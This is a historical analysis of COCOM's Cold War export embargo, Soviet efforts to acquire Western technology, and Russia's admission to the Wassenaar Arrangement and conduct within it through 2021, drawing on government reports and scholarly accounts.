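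Some of the approvals did harm. The Nixon administration allowed Bryant Grinder, an American company, to sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings. The machines probably helped Soviet engineers improve the guidance of their ballistic missiles. A tighter veto would have prevented this sale only if an ally had been stricter than the United States.

The Soviet Union also acquired technology by bypassing licensing altogether. In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T to acquire Western equipment and know-how. By the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB agents around the world were working on this, including some 60 at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. They placed people in Western companies, bribed customs officials and set up dummy firms. The KGB and the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, supplied about 70 percent of the most significant military items obtained from the West,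 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites*.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes how the Soviet Union obtained this technology. Soviet weapons designers sent requests to the Military Industrial Commission, a group of defence industry ministers, which compiled them into lists for the intelligence services and other collectors. The commission set aside about half a billion roubles a year for purchases, equivalent to roughly $1.4 billion in 1980. In the early 1980s it issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and the collectors met about a third of them. Each year they obtained 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of equipment and about 100,000 documents.

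One item on the lists was an American machine for testing memory chips. Soviet engineers obtained it and copied its design, which saved them several hundred person-years of work. Western governments had probably classified or restricted about 76 percent of the acquisitions that Soviet officials considered most important for military research.

US officials published these figures to encourage better protection of Western technology, so they had reason to emphasise Soviet successes. The figures are also some evidence that the embargo worked, since two-thirds of the requests went unmet in a given year and the Soviet Union would not have needed such an expensive organisation to obtain equipment it could buy openly.

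### The pipeline dispute

In the early 1980s several West European governments backed a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to their countries. The US government wanted to stop it, but COCOM generally permitted sales of oil and gas equipment. Adding the equipment to the embargo would have required the consent of the governments backing the pipeline.

After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the United States instead used its own law to impose sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union, and applied them to European companies whose products used American technology. In Lind and Mastanduno's account, Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, complained that the policy was costing British jobs and said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The British were also angry that American farmers could still sell wheat to the Soviet Union. France's foreign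 minister said that the United States had declared economic warfare on its allies.

European governments told their companies to ignore the American order and deliver the equipment. Antony Blinken, later US secretary of state, judged in a 1987 book on the dispute that the sanctions hardly affected the Soviet Union. Japan and Norway accepted American demands after the Toshiba sale because their companies had broken a rule that both governments supported. The allies had never agreed to block the pipeline, and American pressure could not make up for the lack of agreement.

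### Estimating COCOM's effect

Measuring what COCOM achieved would require knowing how far Soviet technology would have advanced without it. Nobody could observe that, so the estimates depend on the judgement of people who were often involved in the policy.

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on the Soviet electronics industry had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Mountain knew the cases well but was assessing his own department's policy. His figure could also mean either the whole lead or only the part that came from the controls.

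The Defense Department later estimated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. It based this estimate on the Farewell documents, named after the code name of a Soviet defector who had worked as an engineer in Directorate T. The documents were good evidence of what the Soviet Union had collected, but converting those acquisitions into years of progress was much less certain. Attributing the whole change to acquisitions also leaves little room for what Soviet engineers achieved themselves. The starting figure is hard to reconcile with Mountain's estimate if his two to five years referred to the whole lead.

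In a broader assessment in 1983, American intelligence agencies judged that the technology available for future Soviet weapons was generally about five years behind the West's, according to the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*. The gap was as much as 15 years in some important areas of computing, while the Soviet Union led in a few fields such as chemical warfare. The agencies did not estimate how much of the gap was due to the embargo rather than other causes.

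Philip Hanson, an economist who studied how the Soviet Union acquired and used Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it delayed progress. His research also gives reason to think the Soviet economy was a larger constraint. In the chemical industry, imported plants left the country dependent on further imports. Managers at one plant would not accept a British supplier's instruction to open a valve until the supplier rewrote it to tell the operator to use both hands and turn the valve three times anticlockwise.

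Lind and Mastanduno build on this work to argue that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because it could not absorb the technology it obtained. Its factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing an unfamiliar machine could make them miss one. Few inventions passed between the military and civilian industries. Engineers who set out to copy a Western chip factory found that Western technology had advanced by the time they finished.

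American officials who wanted strict controls made similar observations. The 1985 white paper blamed continued Soviet dependence on Western innovation on weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy and excessive secrecy. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* attributed the lag in computing partly to disputes between ministries, poor user support and the fear that computers would loosen the state's control of information.

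The argument is less convincing for some military goods. The Leningrad shipyard could benefit from Toshiba's machines simply by making propellers with them, whether or not they helped modernise the Soviet economy. Denial and poor absorption could also reinforce each other. If COCOM forced Soviet buyers to rely on theft more often, it made the technology they obtained harder to use, because a stolen machine comes without the manufacturer's engineers or a supply of spare parts. The Toshiba deal, by contrast, included five years of service and parts, and Western specialists installed the equipment.

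Marks makes a much stronger claim for the controls, calling them critical to the West's victory in the Cold War and perhaps even the key factor alongside NATO. As evidence, Marks says that Russia after 1989 looked more like the America of the early 1950s than the contemporary West, but central planning could have produced the same result without an embargo. Marks also acknowledges that the controls were easier to enforce because the Soviet Union and China had chosen to trade little with the West. Hanson's claim that COCOM probably slowed Soviet military development in some fields is better supported, though no one has managed to separate the size of that effect from the effects of the Soviet system. Lind and Mastanduno expect a similar embargo to achieve less against China, whose companies are much better at absorbing foreign technology.

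## How Russia was brought in, 1990–1996

In 1990 the Soviet Union was still the main target of COCOM's embargo, but by July 1996 Russia was a founding member of COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. Western governments first offered their former adversaries easier trade in return for better export controls. They then closed COCOM and argued for more than a year over whether Russia could join the new arrangement while still arming Iran.

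### Easier trade in return for export controls

In October 1989, as communist rule in Eastern Europe began to collapse, COCOM's members agreed to keep simplifying their controls while protecting their strategic security, according to Hansard (1989). In May 1990 they promised to lift restrictions on Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary once those countries had introduced the export control systems they had pledged. They later made the same offer to Russia and Ukraine. COCOM had made similar deals with neutral countries during the Cold War.

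The members also shortened their industrial list to a "core list", but the Gulf War of 1991 gave them a new reason for controls. Tech Monitor reported that they expected to keep much networking software on the list, because allied forces had found Iraq running an effective command system on widely available programs. Lynn Davis, the State Department official who coordinated the American side of the later negotiations, noted in *The Wassenaar Arrangement* (1996) that suppliers from both East and West, including American companies, had contributed to Iraq's military build-up. Keeping arms from the next Iraq would require the cooperation of all the large suppliers, including Russia.

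The United States proposed an informal body in which COCOM's members could discuss sensitive technology with the former Warsaw Pact states. On 1 June 1992 the members agreed to set up the COCOM Cooperation Forum and to invite target countries that had begun political reform. According to Hansard's *High Technology Exports*, the Forum's main aim was to encourage effective export controls, in return for "significantly wider access" to the goods COCOM restricted. The Forum first met in Paris that November, and NTI counts 42 participating countries. The former targets did not join COCOM itself, so they gained no vote on its lists or on its members' exports.

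Britain wanted to relax the embargo gradually, starting with modest changes in procedure, according to NonPro Archive's *Page 156 from FCO 177-654* (2023), a summary of a Foreign Office paper. COCOM would relax more controls as a country introduced effective export licensing, became more democratic and made progress on arms control, and could eventually stop treating that country as a target. The American position was similar or more cautious. According to NonPro Archive's *Pages 176-179 from FCO 177-654* (2023), American officials also doubted that the invited governments would pay much attention to export controls when they had more urgent problems, and they wanted to give those governments technical help.

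The United States opposed inviting China and Vietnam to the Forum because neither was undergoing major reform. The Foreign Office paper also gave the argument for inviting them, that contact might encourage them to adopt effective controls. As a compromise, it suggested letting them attend once they met the conditions. China still benefited when COCOM agreed in October 1993 to relax its controls on computers (Hansard 1993), gaining easier access to technology without a seat, as it had in the 1980s.

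### Why the members closed COCOM

COCOM's members closed it, though they could have kept and enlarged it. NATO survived the end of the Cold War, and COCOM had already begun to pay more attention to the spread of weapons to other regions. Lipson gives several reasons for the closure. American officials had come to think that the embargo was holding back market reform in Russia and the conversion of its arms factories to civilian production. Governments were also more worried about their own exporters' ability to compete, and members felt that the United States dominated COCOM too much. Former target states saw it as a relic of the Cold War, which made it awkward for them to join.

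A former American diplomat who had handled COCOM affairs warned in 1989 that expanding the club to thirty or forty countries would make unanimous decisions even harder. Lipson thinks this concern helps explain why Wassenaar members cannot veto each other's sales.

Accounts differ on who first sought to end COCOM. The American delegation to Wassenaar traced COCOM's end to the meeting between presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin in Vancouver in April 1993. NTI's account of that summit mentions an agreement to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world high-technology market, but no decision to close COCOM. The journalist Michael Lelyveld wrote that Germany had demanded an end to COCOM when the Soviet Union broke up.

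According to most of the accounts Lipson consulted, Washington tried to save COCOM through reforms, including looser controls on computers in September 1993. Disagreements among the members and pressure from Yeltsin and the Georgian leader, Eduard Shevardnadze, then convinced American officials that it could not last. Davis told the Senate in early 1994 that the United States had proposed a broader replacement to its allies in mid-1993. So there is fairly good evidence that Washington proposed the successor, but it is less clear that Washington was the first to want COCOM closed.

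### More than two years without a club

On 16 November 1993 the 17 members met in The Hague and agreed to end COCOM by 31 March 1994, according to Hansard (1993). They confirmed the decision in the Dutch town of Wassenaar on 29 and 30 March, and COCOM closed the next day. Its staff in Paris reportedly still did not know what part, if any, they would have in its replacement.

According to the official history in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), six countries that had cooperated with COCOM from outside (Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland) joined the negotiations on a successor, which officials called the New Forum. The governments had hoped to have it ready when COCOM closed, but needed until 1996, and some called the interval "NoCom".

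In the meantime, the former members kept applying COCOM's lists under their own laws, but each now decided alone which exports to allow. The Congressional Research Service dates this change to January 1994, well before Russia joined them.

They had also planned national discretion for the new club early on. A draft from a December 1993 meeting, summarised in NonPro Archive's *Pages 7-16 from FCO 177-1303* (2023), already included it. The draft also contained a commitment not to target any state or group of states, and this commitment later appeared in the founding text.

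Russia did not join the negotiations until September 1995. It may have influenced them indirectly before then, since the drafters hoped to admit it and American officials were already discussing their ideas with Moscow in late 1993. But the governments already negotiating had their own reasons for wanting loose rules. The Congressional Research Service found that none of them seemed to favour controls as strong as COCOM's, or the American dominance that had come with them. According to Davis, an American proposal that members notify one another before transfers found no support.

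Washington meanwhile planned to keep withholding some goods from Russia. The State Department drew up a list of highly sensitive items for a "side agreement" on what participants should not supply to Russia and other sensitive destinations, according to NonPro Archive's *Pages 5-8 from FCO 177-1357* (2023).

### Whether to start without Russia

Russian officials broadly welcomed the American ideas in late 1993 but would not endorse them before seeing the details. NonPro Archive's *Pages 11-13 from FCO 177-1357* (2023) also describes Russian complaints about slow replies to a letter on cooperation with COCOM, which France had held up during the unrest in Moscow. Japan resisted admitting Russia immediately unless China also joined. Britain considered Russian participation crucial, and letters from December 1993 summarised in NonPro Archive's *Page 3 from FCO 177/1303* (2023) show that it wanted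 Russian representatives in the talks straight away.

In January 1994 the American and Russian foreign ministers issued a joint statement that Russia wanted to join. That spring, State Department officials said they would oppose its entry as long as it kept selling weapons to Iran, although "it's everybody's goal to have Russia in the regime," Davis said, according to The Moscow Times' *Arms Sales Criticized*. Russia's decision to sell Iran nuclear power reactors further complicated its entry.

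The main obstacle was Russia's existing contracts to sell Iran Kilo-class submarines, T-72 tanks and fighter aircraft. In October 1994 Frans Engering, the Dutch official who chaired the negotiations, still expected the new club to start by the end of the year. At a meeting on 21 and 22 December the United States reportedly pressed to start without Russia. The European governments refused because they thought a club without Russia would be neither effective nor legitimate. They and Japan were less concerned about Iran than the United States was, and were prepared to admit Russia first and settle the arms sales later. In March 1995 the foreign ministers of the European Union suggested inviting Russia to join the discussions.

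The order mattered because admission gave Washington its best chance to demand a concession. Every participant had to agree to let Russia in, but once Russia was a member, no other government would have a vote on its arms sales. Pyotr Litavrin, a Russian official, later wrote that the United States and Canada, with some British sympathy, had delayed Russia's entry to gain political concessions, and had also wanted Russia to improve its export controls.

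### The Gore–Chernomyrdin bargain

Washington and Moscow settled the dispute between themselves. In September 1994 Yeltsin had promised Clinton that Russia would sign no new arms contracts with Iran, though it would complete existing ones. The presidents reaffirmed this in May 1995 and left the details to Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin. On 30 June the two signed a confidential aide memoire recording the terms. According to the Clinton Library's *Russian American Aide Memoire*, the State Department said at the time that the agreement allowed Russia into COCOM's successor.

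Russia agreed not to sign new contracts for arms or related technology and to finish all deliveries by 31 December 1999. It gave the United States a list of the orders it still intended to fill and promised not to enlarge them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Levies Accusations on Gore-Chernomyrdin Deal*, the list reportedly included tanks, armoured vehicles, a submarine, torpedoes and bombs.

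In return, the United States supported Russia as a founding member of the new club. It also said it was prepared to take "appropriate steps" to avoid penalising Russia under American law for the listed deliveries, provided the list was complete and Russia kept its commitments. Joseph Biden, then a senator, quoted these clauses from a leaked copy at a hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *A Review of Gore-Chernomyrdin Diplomacy* (2001). Biden added that the United States had apparently told Russia about past and planned American arms sales to Saudi Arabia.

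John Barker, a State Department official, testified that the United States had "little direct leverage" over Russia (Washington File, *State Nonproliferation Official on Russian Arms Talks*, 2000). He explained that Washington was asking Russia to give up billions of dollars in sales to join a group that would restrict its arms trade even more. Membership alone probably does not explain why Russia agreed. Russia also had reason to avoid American sanctions, and Yeltsin's government wanted access to Western markets and acceptance by Western governments.

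Russian arms sales to Iran fell, though not only because of the bargain. The Arms Control Association cites a congressional estimate that Russia agreed to about $200 million in sales between 1996 and 1999. Moscow's agreements with Iran from 1987 to 1990 had been worth $2.5 billion, according to figures from the defence analyst Anthony Cordesman that Biden quoted. Cordesman attributed the later drop to both American pressure and Iran's shortage of money.

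US officials said that Russia had signed no new contracts for advanced weapons, and Cordesman called its violations minor. But Russia missed the 1999 deadline and continued its deliveries despite American objections. In early 2000 Iran also began receiving five transport helicopters that were reportedly not on the list.

The New York Times published parts of the aide memoire in October 2000, a few weeks before the presidential election in which Gore was running. Republican senators accused him of secretly promising to ignore a law that required sanctions against countries sending destabilising advanced weapons to Iran. The administration replied that it had briefed Congress in 1995, and that the Pentagon had reviewed the listed weapons before Gore signed and found that they would not be destabilising.

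In early November the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, told Washington that Russia would withdraw from the agreement on 1 December and blamed the publicity. *Russia to Bow Out of 1995 Deal Banning Arms Trade With Iran* (Boese, 2000) quotes an American official who called this a "pretext" and said Russia wanted the freedom to sell arms to Iran.

Russia left the agreement but kept its seat in Wassenaar, and could not be removed without its own consent. The United States could threaten sanctions but could no longer withhold membership. Writing the promise into Wassenaar's rules might have given the other members stronger grounds to object, but Russia was not the only obstacle to doing so.

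### The founding meetings

The negotiators welcomed Russia at a meeting on 11 and 12 September 1995, together with Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Lipson notes that Russia's part in the negotiations was somewhat limited because Washington had accepted Russia less than six months before the talks were due to end.

Representatives of 28 countries then met in Wassenaar on 18 and 19 December and agreed to establish the new arrangement. The Arms Control Association's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* dates the agreement to 18 December, but the official declaration is dated 19 December, and the Irish government gave its parliament that date too (Oireachtas, 1996).

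The first plenary meeting, in Vienna on 2 and 3 April 1996, ended in deadlock. Russia disagreed with the other delegations about when members should report undercutting. France and Germany resisted American efforts to name target countries such as Iran and Iraq, and the United States and Germany each wanted their own candidate to run the secretariat. When the meeting resumed on 11 and 12 July, Russia accepted the text it had rejected in April. Argentina, South Korea, Romania, Bulgaria and Ukraine had joined by then, bringing the number of founding members to 33. The members still had not agreed on who would run the secretariat.

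### The admission criteria and China

Wassenaar's original criteria for membership covered what an applicant produced or exported and how effective its export controls were. They also covered whether it followed the policies and control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group, and whether it adhered to the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In 2003 the members added a criterion on whether the applicant already used Wassenaar's lists as a reference for its own controls.

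The Congressional Research Service lists a further criterion, a "responsible" export policy towards Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, but the published criteria do not name those countries. Davis said that all the participants had national policies against sending them arms, or sensitive technology for military purposes. The United States had insisted on this and would demand it of new applicants. Because admission required consensus, Washington could impose the condition on each newcomer even though it had failed to get the four countries named as targets. The condition did not cover advanced technology for civilian use, and Davis still had "serious concerns" about European sales of it to Iran.

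American officials said China had not been invited because it exported arms to Iran and Pakistan and did not meet other criteria. Some participants had wanted to include it. According to Lipson, an early press report said Engering had a mandate to open talks with China about joining later, and Japan hoped China would be a founding member. The United States kept Beijing informed of the negotiations but did not expect it to join at the start.

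Russia and China had both sold arms to Iran, so those sales cannot fully explain China's exclusion. Russia promised to stop its sales, and the European governments refused to start the club without Russia. China had less support. Japan had tied Russia's entry to China's in 1993, but later helped found the club without China. The United States had regarded Russia as a reforming country since the Cooperation Forum, and had kept China out of the Forum because it saw no comparable reform in China.

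### Security, bargaining or norms

Lipson tested three theories of why governments replaced COCOM with a club like Wassenaar. If security was the main reason, either the members would have faced a common threat or a dominant state would have imposed its wishes on the others. That explanation fits COCOM's founding and end reasonably well, but it fits Wassenaar poorly because the members could not agree on which countries were dangerous and the United States did not get the rules it wanted.

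A second possibility is that governments joined because they benefited from membership. A South Korean official, for example, said membership would help the country exchange advanced technology, including supercomputers, with other members. Lipson finds this explanation useful but incomplete, because the governments disagreed about the problem they were trying to solve. American officials thought members would be tempted to cheat and wanted monitoring and enforcement, while the Europeans mainly saw a need to align national policies.

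Lipson therefore gives norms more weight than traditional security studies would. Lipson argues that governments joined partly because respectable states were now expected to control exports, and that members admitted former enemies because they valued inclusive institutions. Lipson cites research by Michael Beck that attributes Russia's early cooperation more to its wish to belong to the Western community of states than to security concerns.

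Lipson concludes that none of the theories is sufficient alone. In Russia's case, bargaining seems to explain at least as much as norms do. Russia negotiated over Iran for more than a year, obtained an assurance about sanctions, and later dropped its promise when it could not lose its seat for doing so.

In 1999, before that withdrawal, Lipson suggested it might be worth admitting states with poor export records because membership could gradually change their behaviour. Lipson cited others who made this argument for engaging China, but accepted that joining a club would not necessarily stop illicit transfers. Four years of membership were not enough to hold Russia to its promise on Iran, though that may be too short for a fair test.

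## What the Wassenaar rules require and what Russia did inside until 2021

The Initial Elements, the founding text that Russia accepted in July 1996, is a few pages long. It commits members to be more open and responsible about transfers of arms and dual-use goods, to prevent destabilising stockpiles. Members may also work together to keep arms and sensitive goods from a country's armed forces if its behaviour seriously worries them. But the text names no such country, and the paragraph that rules out targeting any state also protects genuine civilian trade and every state's right to acquire weapons for self-defence. A government that wants to approve a sale can usually find wording to support it.

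COCOM's members had agreed on their target countries, so they argued mainly about goods, whereas under the Wassenaar Arrangement each government also has to judge the buyer. To make these judgements more consistent, the members produced a paper in 1998 listing questions to consider before a sale, such as whether the buyer needs the weapons for its own defence, how its neighbours would react and whether its engineers could copy the design. The paper is not binding, and the Arrangement has no procedure for settling a case when two governments disagree.

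### Lists and reports

Wassenaar has a Munitions List for weapons and a Dual-Use List for goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Two shorter annexes to the Dual-Use List, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List, contain the items that worry members most. Members agreed to control everything on both main lists, but Russia and Ukraine recorded in a footnote that they regard the Dual-Use List as a "reference list" to help governments select goods. France took the same position until 2009.

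Members also agreed to send one another the following reports.

| Subject of the report | Deadline | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Refused licences for ordinary dual-use items | Twice a year | Totals by item and destination |
| Refused licences for sensitive and very sensitive items | 60 days, preferably 30 | Each case, with the buyer, the stated use and the reason |
| Approved licences or transfers of sensitive and very sensitive items | Twice a year | Totals by item and destination, without the buyer |
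| Deliveries of major conventional arms | Every six months | Quantity, receiving country and usually the model |
| Undercutting on sensitive and very sensitive items | 60 days after approval, preferably 30 | Notice to all other members |

These reports cover only exports to countries outside the club. Admitting Russia meant that other members no longer had to tell one another when they refused a Russian buyer. That buyer could then try a supplier in another member country that had received no warning. The same rule limits what members learn about Russian arms sales. When India, a large buyer of Russian weapons, joined in December 2017, Russia no longer had to report its deliveries there.

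The rule on undercutting is also narrow. A member may approve a sale that another has refused, and it must notify the rest only if the refusal was of an "essentially identical transaction" in the previous three years and the item is on one of the two sensitive lists. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), a study of all four clubs by the US Congress's audit office, found that less sensitive items made up more than 75 percent of the dual-use entries, so for most of the list a government can undercut another without notifying the other members. Even where the rule applies, the notice may arrive after the goods have left. Lipson notes that it is useful only if the governments discuss the sale while they can still stop it.

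### One machine tool under both clubs

Suppose a Chinese aircraft factory orders a five-axis milling machine from a German company, and American officials suspect the factory of making missile parts.

In 1984, if the machine was under COCOM's general embargo, the West German government had to send an exception request to Paris. The United States could stop the sale by objecting, even if every other member approved, and it did not have to prove its suspicion. West Germany could override the objection only by declaring a national interest exception, which members very rarely did.

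In 2004 the German government would have decided alone. The company would still have needed a licence because the machine was on the Wassenaar list, and German officials might have refused it or attached conditions. But if they believed the factory's statement that it made parts for airliners, they could have approved the sale over American objections. If Washington had recently refused an American company an essentially identical sale, and the machine was on the Sensitive List, Germany would have had to notify the other members of this undercutting within 60 days of its approval. If Washington had only delayed the American application, or no American company had applied, Germany would have had no undercutting to report. The outcome would have been the same if Russia had not been a member.

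### A technology that no list covers

One member can keep a new kind of machine off the Wassenaar control list even if every other member wants it there, as was also true in COCOM. A COCOM member could sell an unlisted machine to a Soviet factory without asking COCOM for approval. A Wassenaar member can sell one without breaking any commitment to the club, although other governments may still control such machines under their own laws.

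In both clubs, a single objecting member could also keep an old item on the list. In COCOM this preserved every member's veto over sales of the item to the target countries, so the strictest government had much to gain from refusing to remove it. Under Wassenaar, a listed item needs only a national licence, which the seller's government can grant.

A Wassenaar listing may restrict exports very little, as the case of high-performance computers shows. In early 2002 both the Wassenaar list and US regulations controlled computers above 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). The United States was resisting other members' attempts to change or abolish this measure. But its own rules contained an exception, and in January 2002 the president announced that American companies could sell computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS to countries such as China, India and Russia without a licence.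 Several members accused Washington of acting alone. According to GAO, they agreed that September to raise the common threshold to the American figure.

| Disagreement between members | Result in COCOM | Result in Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a new item to the list | The item stays off and members may sell it | The item stays off and members may sell it |
| Removing an old item from the list | The item stays on, and members can veto sales to target countries | The item stays on, but each government can license it |
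| Selling an embargoed or listed item to a doubtful buyer | The sale stops | The seller's government decides |

The consensus rule therefore favoured restriction in COCOM mainly because the members also applied it to individual sales, which Wassenaar leaves to national discretion.

Two reference pages describe the Wassenaar and COCOM vetoes incorrectly. NTI writes that Wassenaar has no veto over revisions to its lists, but the founding text requires consensus for all decisions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) states that COCOM had no veto over proposed exports, but this conflicts with the refusals recorded in the 1970s.

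### Russia and the fight over reporting

Russia began trying to limit the reporting rules before the Wassenaar Arrangement was operating. At the April 1996 meeting, it wanted governments to report undercutting sales only after completing them, while the other delegations wanted notice when a government issued the licence. The United States refused to set up the secretariat until Russia gave way.

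Russia may have had a commercial motive. A press report that Lipson cites alleged that Moscow had insisted on using other countries' refusals as leads for its own exporters. A refusal notice would help them because it identifies a buyer, the product and the quantity. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also writes that Russia tended to treat the exchanges as opportunities to gather intelligence. Neither account describes a sale that Russia won this way. Any member with a competing industry would have the same temptation.

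In the following years Russia often opposed fuller reporting. France joined it in 1997 in resisting any move beyond the existing exchange of information, according to the Arms Control Association's *Divisions Still Impede Wassenaar Export Control Regime at Plenary*. A year later the United States proposed ten more categories of weapons for members to report, including transport helicopters and ground-to-air missiles. France and Russia blocked the proposal, according to the association's *Little Progress at Wassenaar Export Control Regime Plenary*. France argued that members should improve the existing system before adding to it.

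The most important attempt at reform came in 1999, when members reviewed the arrangement. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States proposed that members report individual exports instead of totals, report on every listed item and give much more information before exporting. It also proposed barring members from selling goods that another member had refused to supply. Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked these reforms. The Arms Control Association's *Wassenaar Members Remain Divided on Arrangement's Scope* likewise called Russia the member most resistant to change, and said that a few countries had prevented what most members wanted.

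The British government told Parliament in January 2000 that a "small minority" of countries, which it did not name, had prevented members from reporting small arms, smaller warships and short-range missiles (Hansard, 2000). It also regretted that members had not agreed to report refused sales of military equipment or to identify the end-user in every notice of a refused dual-use sale.

Some governments feared that others would use any change to restrict their legitimate arms trade, according to an Arms Control Association account of the 2001 plenary. Russia had particular reason to worry, since Washington had made it promise to give up sales to Iran before letting it join. In 2002 Russia again blocked reports on small arms exports, according to the association's *Wassenaar Members Adopt Small Arms Initiative*, but a year later it joined the consensus to introduce them. Several other proposals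 also passed after an initial defeat.

| Proposal | Defeat | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Report armoured bridging vehicles | 2000, as part of a wider proposal | Adopted in 2001 |
| Report warships of 150 to 750 tonnes | 1999 | Adopted in 2002 |
| Report small arms | 1999 and 2002 | Adopted in 2003 |
| Report individual approvals of dual-use exports | 1999 | Still totals in the 2014 text |
| Forbid undercutting | 1999 | Still allowed in 2023 |

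Members gradually agreed to report more kinds of weapons, but they did not agree to give one another more control over individual sales. Russia's opposition delayed some reforms by only a few years. The reforms that never passed would have affected exporters more directly, and other governments also had reasons to oppose them.

### Russia's arms sales and its own reports

Membership did not require Russia to give up any particular customer. Russia broke a separate promise to the United States by continuing to deliver weapons to Iran after 1999, but Wassenaar's rules left that decision to Moscow. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concludes that membership did not bring the expected improvement in Russia's decisions on exports to unstable regions.

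US officials told GAO that Russia had lacked an effective export control system when it joined and still lacked one in 2002. They thought its enforcement and penalties were inadequate. But some American and foreign officials preferred to have Russia in the clubs because they hoped to influence its controls and behaviour.

Outsiders cannot check how fully Russia reported its exports and refusals, because members keep these reports confidential. Lipson writes that all the founding members had reported to the UN's public register of conventional arms, but only half supplied dual-use data for Wassenaar's first voluntary exchange in September 1996. Participation had improved substantially by March 1997.

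GAO examined members' refusal notices from 1997 to 2001 and found that about 36 percent arrived on time. Wassenaar's secretariat objected that no reliable conclusion was possible until it had finished entering the notices in a new database. Across the four clubs, three countries had submitted 66 percent of all refusal notices, while many members had never submitted any. GAO withheld the names of countries other than the United States because the information was classified, so Russia's share is unknown. Russia could not have been the only cause of the gaps, because many members failed to report.

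Approvals were also hard to follow because, according to US officials, members combined them into totals too general to show which items had gone to whom, or whether one government had undercut another. A member could report all its approvals on time and still conceal a sale that its partners would have questioned.

Russia sometimes cooperated. American diplomats called its overall role at the December 2008 plenary "unexpectedly cooperative", in a cable published by WikiLeaks (2008). Just before the meeting, Russia proposed adding a discussion of arms in conflict zones. The diplomats saw this as an attempt to promote its own view of its war with Georgia that August over South Ossetia, a breakaway Georgian region, but no member blocked the idea. NTI records that members agreed to put destabilising accumulations of arms on the agenda of later meetings.

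Much less is publicly known about Russia's conduct from then until 2021. Members admitted in those years needed Russia's consent, as Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had in 2005. In the 1990s Russia had asked the club to admit Belarus and Kazakhstan, but neither has become a member. The consensus rule thus gave Russia a veto over new members but also limited its influence over who joined.

### Shoulder-fired missiles and regular list updates

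One of the most detailed agreements among Wassenaar's members covers shoulder-fired missiles (MANPADS), which terrorists could use against airliners. One person can carry such a missile, and a single hit can bring down an aircraft. The Arms Control Association's *Wassenaar Arrangement Agrees On MANPADS Export Criteria* describes the first guidelines, from 2000. Two years later, after attackers tried to shoot down a civilian aircraft in Kenya, the members decided to revisit their policy.

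Boese reports in *Wassenaar Endorses Steps to Deny Terrorists Arms* that Wassenaar members agreed in December 2003 to tighten the controls, pass tougher laws on arms brokers and share information on small arms exports. Under the missile guidelines, members may sell the missiles only to governments or their authorised agents, and senior officials must decide on each sale separately. The buyer must promise not to re-export the missiles without the seller's consent and to report any loss or theft.

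Under the guidelines, buyers should also count the missiles at least once a month, guard the stores around the clock and require two authorised people to be present whenever anyone enters. Where the design permits, they should store missiles and firing mechanisms far enough apart that thieves who break into one site cannot easily reach the other. In 2007 the members added that sellers should be able to confirm, possibly through inspections, that buyers are keeping their promises.

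Russia, a major maker of these missiles, accepted all these conditions. The guidelines are not binding, and there is no public count of how many sales they prevented. But the guidelines show that members could agree on strict conditions, even for their own exports, when they all feared the same misuse.

The members also kept the control lists reasonably current. They removed common civilian telecommunications equipment from the lists in 1998, according to the Arrangement's official statement. In 2002 they relaxed controls on digital computers and general-purpose microprocessors and tightened them on chips built to withstand radiation. They added controls on spacecraft equipment in 2012 and on internet surveillance systems in 2013, according to NTI's record of the annual meetings. The members cancelled their 2020 meetings because of the pandemic and left the previous year's lists in force,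 but agreed on further updates in 2021.

This record shows that Russia did not veto every new control, but the number of failed proposals is unclear because the published statements mostly announce what members agreed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says that Russia occasionally obstructed list updates.

Members were also sometimes slow to apply list changes they had agreed on. The European Union adopted the changes of December 2000 within three months, while the United States took 15 months to finish. Argentina had no controls on dual-use exports until June 2000, more than three years after joining. The United States did not propose rules for the 2013 surveillance controls until 2015, and a year later it acknowledged that members needed to renegotiate those controls.

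A former head of the secretariat told GAO that there had been "no spectacular results" but that matters would be worse without the arrangement. Members gained a common list to write into their laws and a regular place to exchange warnings. It is unknown how many dangerous sales this prevented, because governments also used sanctions, intelligence and diplomatic pressure to stop them.

### How much of the weakness came from Russia

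For *Strengthening Multilateral Export Controls* (2002), Beck, Craft and two colleagues at the University of Georgia interviewed or surveyed more than a hundred officials and experts on the four clubs. Their study called Russia's participation "especially problematic" because its obstruction had held back closer coordination. But it also blamed the consensus rule, weak national controls, disagreements over which countries were dangerous, and a lack of attention from political leaders in the United States and Europe. Excluding Russia would have removed only some of these causes.

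COCOM's members chose national discretion almost two years before Russia joined the negotiations, so Russia did not impose it. But their hope of admitting Russia may have made them more willing to give up their vetoes.

Russia was one of several countries that opposed a rule requiring advance notice of arms sales to troubled regions. The Congressional Research Service also names France and Germany as opponents, so leaving Russia out would not have produced such a rule.

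Russia's responsibility for the failure to forbid undercutting is harder to judge. If only Russia and Ukraine opposed the American proposal in 1999, a club without them could have adopted this substantial reform, which would have made one member's refusal binding on all the others. But France had resisted stronger rules in each of the two previous years. Once Russia had blocked the proposal, other doubtful governments did not need to oppose it openly, so their silence is weak evidence that they would have accepted it.

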